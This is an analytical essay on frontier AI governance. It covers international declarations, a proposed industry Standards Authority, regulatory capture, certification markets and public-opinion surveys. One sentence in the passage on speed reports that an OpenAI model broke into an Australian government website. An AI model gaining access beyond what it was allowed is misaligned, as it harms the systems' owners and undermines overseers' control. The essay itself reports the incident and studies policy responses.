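| United States | No | No | No | No (attended) |
| China | Signed | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | Signed | No | No (attended) |
| France | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |

The February 2025 declaration was the vaguest. About 60 signatories agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States gave no clear reason for refusing to sign, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. But Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech that day that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector", as TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reported.

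One government objected to the declaration because it disliked regulation, but Britain said it wanted something more concrete. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. The prime minister's spokesperson added that Britain would sign only what it judged to be in its national interest.

Governments voiced their doubts about one another most openly over military AI. In February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles on keeping humans accountable for AI weapons. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* reports that officials there described a dilemma in which a country that limited itself could fall behind rivals with fewer constraints. The principles were not legally binding, so a country could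 have signed and later changed its mind.

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two Finnish leaders and the president of the European Commission, which may be why some newspapers counted 21 or 22 countries.

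Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a statement in which leaders say they want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious proposal is for UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models cross certain thresholds. The article notes that the statement doesn't set those thresholds, create the institution or bind anyone.

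Stubb left room for reluctant governments. He would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN system, but kept the form open because some governments distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He and Støre also chose not to ask for a pause. Stubb hoped the United States and China would eventually join, and argued that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

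Countries without a leading frontier developer have more to gain from such rules and less to lose. They face the same cyberattacks as other countries but can't order an American or Chinese company to change its model. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, supported the statement because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations, which would help governments that can't afford large testing teams.

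Only six governments signed the Paris Call in November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that neither the United States nor China had signed. Bessent took part in the meeting, so a lack of contact doesn't explain the American absence. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported. That objection is a likely reason for the US refusal, though Kratsios wasn't talking about the Paris Call.

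Britain and Japan also took part without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said states could oversee models differently, according to Libnanews. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain may prefer to shape a standard through its own presidency, though it could do that and still sign the Call. Its 2025 complaint doesn't explain its absence from the September statement, which dealt directly with security risks.

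The positions of France and Germany are less clear. France did not sign the September statement and Germany did not sign the Paris Call, although the two texts contain many of the same requests. Neither missing signature is good evidence of opposition, since each country signed the other text and both remain open for signature.

### What AI institutes gain and risk by sharing test results

A government that can't test every frontier model itself could use another government's results. ABC Color reports that the Paris Call's signatories want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes. Governments can share testing work by agreeing on a method, testing the same model separately and comparing scores, or exchanging findings about an unreleased model.

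A small institute could learn about a model it had no access to. A large one could check whether its results hold up when another team repeats the test. If two institutes get different answers, they may have prompted the model differently or set different standards for success, and finding the cause improves both tests. Developers could save time as well. A company that wants to release a model in five countries would rather undergo one agreed set of tests than five overlapping ones.

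The most useful results are also the riskiest to share. If an institute describes how to bypass a safeguard and the description leaks before the developer fixes the problem, criminals could use it. Details about an unreleased model could reveal a company's progress to competitors. Where access is voluntary, a developer that learned its secrets had been shared abroad could refuse to let the institute test its next model.

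The draft order of May 2026 would have made this harder, because the National Security Agency could not freely send classified findings to other countries. Its partners might receive a warning without the evidence behind it. They would then have to trust American judgement, even though checking one another's work is one of the main reasons to share results.

Governments can also use evaluation results to promote their own companies. In September 2025, the American centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as evidence of American dominance in AI. The findings may have been accurate, but his announcement would have given Chinese officials a reason to be wary of sharing more information with the centre.

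Institutes could reduce these risks by sharing methods and general findings while withholding dangerous details and trade secrets. This would make tests more comparable, but it would not let a government verify another country's claim that a particular model is safe.

### Would common standards help China?

Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him and many executives and officials who have made similar arguments, but the article rejects the idea of a race.

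Their strongest argument starts from the possibility that a lead in AI could become permanent. If models do much of the work of building better models, the country with the best ones may keep pulling ahead. It could also gain a military advantage before its rivals had time to respond. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. A delay of a few months could then matter a great deal. If American developers led by six months, a 90-day review that applied only to their releases would halve their lead in deployed models.

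A common standard that applied to both countries might constrain the United States more than China in practice. An American company that broke the rules would risk exposure by journalists, former employees or evidence in a lawsuit. Foreign inspectors would probably learn much less about a Chinese developer if the Chinese state wanted to protect it. All three Chinese signatories were also among the eight companies that had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, which is some evidence of weak follow-through.

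Standards can also affect which models the rest of the world buys. David Sacks has said that winning the race means having the world run on American technology instead of China's. If Chinese officials helped write the common tests, they could push for requirements that suited Chinese companies. Hess reported in August that the Trump administration was weighing more direct protection, a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies.

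This case is strong against a rule that only the United States follows, but weaker against a standard if both countries can verify compliance. If inspections showed that Chinese developers were taking the same precautions, the rule would not give them the same advantage. Opponents of such a standard would have to show that reliable inspection is impossible, or that the United States would lose more even if both sides complied.

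Critics argue that the race rests partly on a misunderstanding of Chinese policy. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and dealing with problems such as an ageing population. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades without any single country winning a race for them.

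China's actions offer some support for this reading. Its government has not pooled the country's computing power in one national project, which it would probably need to do to build AGI at the scale American companies imagine. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are instead competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

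Some evidence suggests otherwise. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. Chinese companies may also spend less because they can't buy enough advanced chips, and could change course if more became available. An official plan shows what a government wants to emphasise, which may differ from what it does in secret. A country that wants AI mainly for its economy can still build a dangerous model or ignore an inconvenient rule.

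In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that treating AI as a contest makes governments value speed over safety, share less information and see even a rival's precautions as strategic moves. For example, an American proposal for inspections could look like spying, and a Chinese proposal for a pause could look like an attempt to catch up. If either government refused the other's proposal, the refusal would seem to confirm the other's suspicions.

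Shortly before a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the United States published an AI plan whose opening line described a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at the meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures, according to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended. This is one person's account, but it suggests that American policy can weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most likely to support a common standard.

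Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic for now and doesn't claim that trust already exists. The essay proposes technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Such communication could matter if a malfunctioning Chinese system disrupted an American power grid, because officials in Washington might have only minutes to decide whether the disruption was an accident or an attack.

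The United States and China have started with a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the United States announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel was easier to accept than a common testing standard because both governments can use it without slowing their developers or admitting foreign inspectors. But neither government will learn from it whether the other would comply with such a standard.

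## Who is seen as entitled to write the rules

Governments and companies that reject a shared AI standard often object to who wrote it as well as to its content, as Trump did at the UN and Meta did over the EU Code. The author's legitimacy matters most when nobody can force a company to comply, which is the case for most frontier AI standards.

### Self-interest, approval and habit

*Managing Legitimacy* (1995), by the sociologist Mark Suchman, is one of the standard accounts of how organisations gain legitimacy. It defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of its society, and distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy.

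An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it out of self-interest. A developer might accept a testing body because its certificate reassures customers, or because the developer has a seat on its board and expects to be heard.

An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing. They may base that judgement on its results, its procedures, the character of its leaders, or whether it is the right kind of organisation for the job. Someone could admire a company's engineers and still think that companies should not decide how much risk the public should bear.

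An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people accept it without judging it, either because it makes sense to them or because they are so used to it that they can't picture an alternative. Most drivers, for example, stop at a red light without asking who made the rule.

Suchman thought legitimacy was harder to win through moral approval than through benefits, and hardest to win through habit, but that the harder kinds lasted longer. A new body for AI can't rely on habit, so it has to offer benefits and win moral approval, and these aims can conflict. If it gives every large developer a seat on its board, developers will like it better, but outsiders will see companies supervising themselves.

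### Why people obey rules they dislike

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied how legitimacy affects obedience to everyday laws. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), his team interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen residents of Chicago by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later.

The interviewers asked how often people had broken six laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought the police were to catch them, whether their friends would disapprove, and whether they considered each offence morally wrong. Tyler measured legitimacy by asking whether people felt obliged to obey laws they disagreed with and whether they supported the police and courts.

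People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler took their other answers into account. Obedience was linked more strongly to their own sense of right and wrong than to legitimacy, and only weakly to the risk of punishment.

The second round of interviews helped to show where legitimacy comes from, because some people had dealt with the police or a court between the two rounds. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly tended to think better of the authorities afterwards, and getting the result they wanted mattered much less. In a related article, Tyler found that people judged fairness partly by whether they had a chance to present their side, whether officials seemed honest and unbiased, and whether anyone could correct a mistake.

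The study has two weaknesses. People reported their own offences, and someone who already respects the police may both obey the law and remember an encounter more kindly. Interviewing the same people twice reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and found little evidence that treating people more fairly causes them to break fewer laws.

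Letting people comment on a decision can also make it seem fairer to them, even if their comments don't influence it. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Students who could comment before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who could comment only afterward still thought it fairer than did those who had no say. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the people drafting an AI standard listened to them.

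### From citizens to companies

The people who run a company may feel obliged to follow rules, even though the company itself can't. In 2005, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader found that employees' willingness to follow workplace rules had more to do with whether they thought the rules were legitimate and matched their own values than with rewards and punishments.

There is also some evidence about whole organisations. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes that the government inspected more than once. Homes improved more between inspections if their managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

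A frontier developer differs greatly from a nursing home, where one manager may decide most things. Investors and lawyers also influence a developer's decisions, so an obligation that its researchers feel strongly may have little effect on what it does. A developer may also have more to lose by complying than a driver, who loses a few minutes by obeying the speed limit. If the developer waits for an outside test, a rival could launch first.

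Unlike Tyler's drivers, companies also help make the rules that bind them. A company that dislikes the result therefore has a reason to complain that the procedure was unfair, which is easy to do and sounds better than complaining about the expense.

Legitimacy probably matters most where a rule leaves room for judgement and obeying it requires fairly little sacrifice. If engineers respect the body that wrote an incident-reporting rule, they may report a borderline case that they could have kept quiet about. The same respect is less likely to persuade a board to give up a three-month lead.

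### Participation and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. A parliament relies heavily on input legitimacy because voters choose its members. A central bank relies more on output legitimacy. Nobody elects the officials who set interest rates, but people tolerate this while inflation stays low.

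Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably an institution works between receiving people's views and producing a result. This is close to what Tyler's respondents meant by fairness.

A testing body run by experts would depend mainly on its results for its legitimacy, and results in AI safety are hard to see. A central bank's results are easier to judge because everyone can observe inflation. If no AI model causes a catastrophe for five years, the tests may have worked, or the models may never have been that dangerous. Because the testing body couldn't easily demonstrate success, it would have more need of a procedure that people trust.

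### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under a federal agency's supervision.

The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes much of Hassabis's proposal. He wanted the body to have federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would provide most of the money so that the body could pay for leading researchers and enough computing power. The body would decide which models counted as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks.

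Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open models but exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios that other leading developers agreed at a high level, and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Within days, the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy).

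That version depended on the executive order, which later stalled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then turned to the body that The Information described in September, which would have no government oversight. OpenAI said the idea grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

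李 relays the most detailed account of its planned work. The Standards Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should also test models itself, or who could join. The group did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but might include them later if their models became capable enough.

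The largest gap in the companies' plan is enforcement. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what powers the authority would have. A private body could publish a bad result, withhold a certificate or expel a member. Hassabis's original plan would eventually have kept untested models off the American market, but only the government can do that, so the companies lost the plan's strongest penalty when they dropped federal oversight.

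By early December 2026, the Standards Authority still appeared to be a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but better sources do not support this. Most accounts of the body's name and functions come from The Information's report, which The Next Web said it had not independently verified.

### How the plan looks to those it would affect

The Standards Authority has pragmatic appeal for its three founders. They could share the cost of developing tests and get more assurance about each other's precautions. They might also find it easier to persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary.

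The reported search for leaders also looks like an attempt to win moral approval. According to 李, the working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran Joe Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Some of these people had not been approached. Respected figures from both parties would reassure many people in Washington, but they can't replace a fair procedure. It would matter little who served as chief executive if the three companies could dismiss that person after a damaging finding.

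Comparing the Standards Authority to FINRA makes an unfamiliar body easier to understand, which is a small step toward cognitive legitimacy. The comparison could also mislead people, because a federal agency supervises FINRA, while the reported plan for the Standards Authority doesn't include a supervisor.

Mark Zuckerberg objects to the board itself, not only to its design. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that no private or public entity should govern AI safety on the industry's behalf. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he also argues developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If he means this, neither a seat for Meta nor restored federal oversight would win him over. He did sign the White House Accord, but it leaves each company in charge of its own safeguards.

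Aidan Gomez of Cohere has called the leading American AI developers a "cartel" and suspects them of using safety to protect their lead. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere's record makes his position more believable, because the company signed the EU Code and the Paris Call and so accepts detailed standards when someone other than its largest rivals is in charge. But its commercial interest could explain the same choices.

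Foreign developers also object that the standards body would be American. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why Chinese companies would heed it, since the only incentive Hassabis offered them was access to the American market. The Standards Authority can't offer even that without government backing. China had called for a global organisation open to every country.

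### How the EU wrote its Code

The drafting of the EU Code is a useful comparison because far more people took part, and many of them were still unhappy.

The AI Act required the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, so the drafting began with a mandate from elected legislators. The Office invited developers, researchers, campaigners, copyright holders and others to take part, and nearly a thousand joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and finished the Code in July 2025, more than two months late.

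| | EU Code of Practice | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | EU legislators, through the AI Act | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who writes the text | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | Not settled |
| Who can comment | About a thousand participants | No public consultation announced |
| Published drafts | Three before the final text | None |
| What a company risks by staying out | It must prove in another way that it obeys the Act | No penalty announced |

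The comparison puts the Standards Authority at a disadvantage because its plan was a few months old, while the other process was finished. The founders could still publish drafts and ask for comments.

In February 2025, executives at Meta and Google criticised the draft, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said it would impose unworkable requirements. In March, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft weakened what they had passed. It had moved some risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that month because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information.

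Kaplan and the legislators both appealed to the Act. Kaplan thought the drafters had added to it, while the legislators thought the drafters had taken something away. Their complaints show how much weight each side gave to the original mandate, but don't prove that the drafters found the right balance, because one side could be right. Critics of the Standards Authority have no equivalent text to hold its founders to.

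In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had much less opportunity to make their case. The AI Office had a reason to treat developers differently, since only they could explain whether a given test was practical. But the workshops also gave developers a chance to argue for weaker duties, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the discussion was technical.

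The final text partly addressed the legislators' concerns. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also follow a process for identifying other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. Organisations representing authors, musicians and other copyright holders said in July 2025 that the finished Code had failed to protect them.

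It is hard to say whether this participation persuaded companies to sign. Most of the large American developers did, but the AI Act gave them a legal reason to. Meta had the same opportunities as its competitors to influence the text and still refused to sign. The process more clearly improved the quality of the argument, because the drafts were public and critics could point to a sentence they disliked and see whether the next version changed it.

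### Expertise and speed

Defenders of an industry body point out that developers understand frontier models better than anyone else. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would update its tests every quarter at first and discard those that had become too easy for models. Legislatures can't work at that speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

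The argument over who should write the rules is partly about money. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computing power and people whom developers also want to hire. Members of the working group doubted that the government's testing centre had the resources, and an industry body could pay more.

This is a strong case for using the industry's money and knowledge, but a weaker one for letting the industry control the body. A government could charge developers a fee, use the money to hire experts, and consult the companies on technical questions. Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute already employs specialists who test frontier models.

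The record on speed is mixed. Hassabis wanted his body running within months, and its successor had not reliably launched by early December. Meanwhile, Australia's government announced a new regulator with mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). An OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website in June, and the company did not tell the government until September. The announcement does not mean the regulator is working yet, but it suggests that governments can move quickly after a scare.

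The better argument for a private body may be that it could start before Congress agrees on anything, and the government could take over or adopt its tests later. Brookings recommended something similar in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, published two weeks before Hassabis's proposal. It urged G7 governments to accept AI executives' earlier offer of common standards if governments and civil society took part and someone could enforce the standards.

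### Capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. People often allege it when an industry supports a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their test, an accuser should say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for that shift.

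Nobody can yet use this test to prove that industry has captured the Standards Authority, because the Authority has no rules to examine. But critics can point to an unusual opportunity for capture. The term normally describes an industry gradually winning over a public agency, but here the leading companies would create the agency themselves.

The founders of the Standards Authority could benefit from writing the rules even if every rule were honest. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers discuss. The founders might sincerely want excellent tests for biological weapons and never get round to a rule on how quickly they may use AI to build its successor.

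Another danger is that membership rules can make it too easy for one side to recruit enough voters to decide a standard. In the early 1980s, the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. They won by 394 votes to 390, and they had followed the association's rules on joining and voting. The tubing's maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to exempt this kind of lobbying from antitrust law.

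Discussing AI, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

### Open models and public law

李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority could create a barrier to entry and shut out the developers of open models. These developers would escape the first round of tests, but they would be at a disadvantage later if they had to meet standards written without them.

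A rule that suits closed models can be impossible for developers of open models to follow. Suppose the Standards Authority required developers to withdraw a model within 24 hours of discovering a serious flaw. OpenAI could switch off access to its service, but a developer could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. If developers of open models helped write the rule, they might instead propose testing such models more thoroughly before release.

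Developers who can't withdraw a model aren't entitled to a looser standard. A dangerous model is no safer because its developer can't withdraw it, and some experts would say it needs stricter tests for that reason. Hassabis had reserved places on his board for open-source representatives, which would at least have let the board discuss the disagreement with them.

The remaining complaint is that a private body could displace public law. Such a body cannot repeal California's SB 53, but legislators might decide they no longer need to act, and the White House was already waiting for the three companies to agree. 李 quotes someone who worked on the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

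Two of the founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, also want public rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that their leaders renewed their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November. But a private body could delay a law even if its founders sincerely wanted one, because a legislator who opposes regulation could cite the body as a reason to wait.

Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, seems to accept that experts lack the authority to settle everything. When he launched a set of AI principles with King Charles in December, he said that deep questions about AI's effects "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

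### Competing certifiers under public authority

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a way to use private expertise without letting the industry decide what counts as safe. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and first made the proposal with Hadfield in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI. They set it out again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.
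2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
3. Every developer covered by the law must buy the services of one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

The private regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods. One might specialise in open models and design tests for them, which would partly address the complaint about exclusion. The proposal also addresses the complaint about public law, because elected officials set the goal and the law makes participation compulsory. The Standards Authority would also accredit auditors, but that would let the developers' own organisation decide who was qualified to judge them.

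A weaker version makes certification optional but rewards developers who get it. Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that developers who opted in should get protection from some lawsuits, and a California bill, SB 813, offered certified developers an advantage in court. This again raises the worry about displacing public law, because someone harmed by a certified model could find it harder to win damages.

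Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer. Developers would choose which certifier regulates them, and might prefer a lenient one. The small number of customers makes this worse, because even an honest certifier would know how much business it could lose by failing a model. If three certifiers shared nine developers equally, a certifier would lose a third of its business if one client left because its model failed.

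An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that auditors hired by the companies they check may misreport, and that a government can reduce this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that the auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

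The White House Accord resembles the old system in Gujarat because each company hires its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the government should assign AI certifiers instead, or at least pay them from a common fund. That would reduce the competition Hadfield and Clark want, since certifiers couldn't win clients by having better methods. The government could preserve some competition by giving more work to certifiers whose results held up when someone repeated their tests.

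Pollution tests are much easier to repeat than tests of AI models. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a number in the same units, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, and the event they are trying to prevent may never happen. The government would therefore still need some experts who could test frontier models and judge the certifiers' work, though fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

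Certifiers could also help with rules that cross borders. Hadfield and Clark suggest that one private regulator could hold licences from several governments, so a developer wouldn't need separate approval in each country. A Canadian company might accept such a regulator more readily than supervision by its American rivals. For this to work between China and the United States, each would have to trust a certifier that the other had licensed, and each would have reason to suspect the certifier of passing on its own developers' secrets.

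## What the public and officials think of companies, regulators and safety rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.28. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

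People can easily agree that AI needs regulation when the question mentions no downsides. The researchers therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages and can't have everything they like.

### How the experiment worked

Each participant saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side. The proposals had three features, each with two versions:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
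- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

A computer chose the versions at random. One pair might compare a national safety rule made by technology firms with an international innovation rule made by governments. Participants picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. They did this for nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

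The reason for a single choice is hard to tell, because someone who picks the national safety rule may care about safety, trust technology firms or dislike international rules. But the participants judged 256,302 proposals in total, and because the computer combined the features at random, safety proposals had, on average, the same mix of authors and levels as innovation proposals. If participants chose safety proposals more often, the proposals' purpose must be the reason.

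People chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals, a 12-point advantage for safety. They also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by roughly 3 points each.

These figures understate how strongly people preferred one purpose over another. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so that purpose won and lost once each. Without those pairs, safety won about 60 percent of the time. By the same calculation, governments beat technology firms only about 53 percent of the time.

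The preference for government rules is also less stable than the preference for safety. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, so people probably had almost no preference at first about who wrote the rules. The preference for safety did not change significantly across the sets. About 39 percent of participants failed a demanding test of careful reading, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

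The experiment did not cover testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It also gave only two options for who writes the rules, so it can't show what people would think of a self-regulatory organisation under a government agency, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposed.

### Where countries differed

| Country | Purpose | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
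| China | Leaned towards safety, but not significantly | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The result for India is uncertain because the main text reports a modest preference for safety, while the supplement reports that it falls just short of statistical significance. Only about 5 percent of the Indian participants had little education, so the survey company gave them extra weight to match the population, and some counted for as much as 17 average participants. Without the weights, the preference for safety was statistically significant in both India and China.

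Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more value on growth from new technology. Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to rules from companies because they doubt that their governments can manage AI. People in the two leading AI powers may see less reason to share control with other countries. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

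People had a stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as risky, thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in technology firms or government predicted whether people supported regulation.

Trust did affect whom people wanted to write the rules. Those who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly, while those who trusted technology companies had only a slight preference for government rules. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the researchers had not planned them in advance.

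An earlier American survey, from 2023, found a closer link between trust and support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), people who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The two studies asked different questions, which may explain the disagreement. Bullock and colleagues asked about support for slowing AI development or banning some systems. Someone who trusts AI companies could easily agree that AI requires regulation but see no need for a ban.

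### Trust in companies and in government

Three American surveys asked about both companies and the government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports one by the Pew Research Center. Anthropic (2026) commissioned another from the polling company YouGov. The polling company Verasight ran the third and published the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

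| Survey | Date and sample | What it measured | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, or in the US government to regulate it effectively | 59% | 67% |
| Anthropic | November to December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% | 20% (federal) |
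| Verasight | June 2026, 1,690 adults | Who should generally have the final say when they disagree over safety | 16% | 49% |

More people lack confidence in the government than in companies, yet about three times as many would give the final say to the government as to companies. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect officials to regulate badly and still think they should have the final say.

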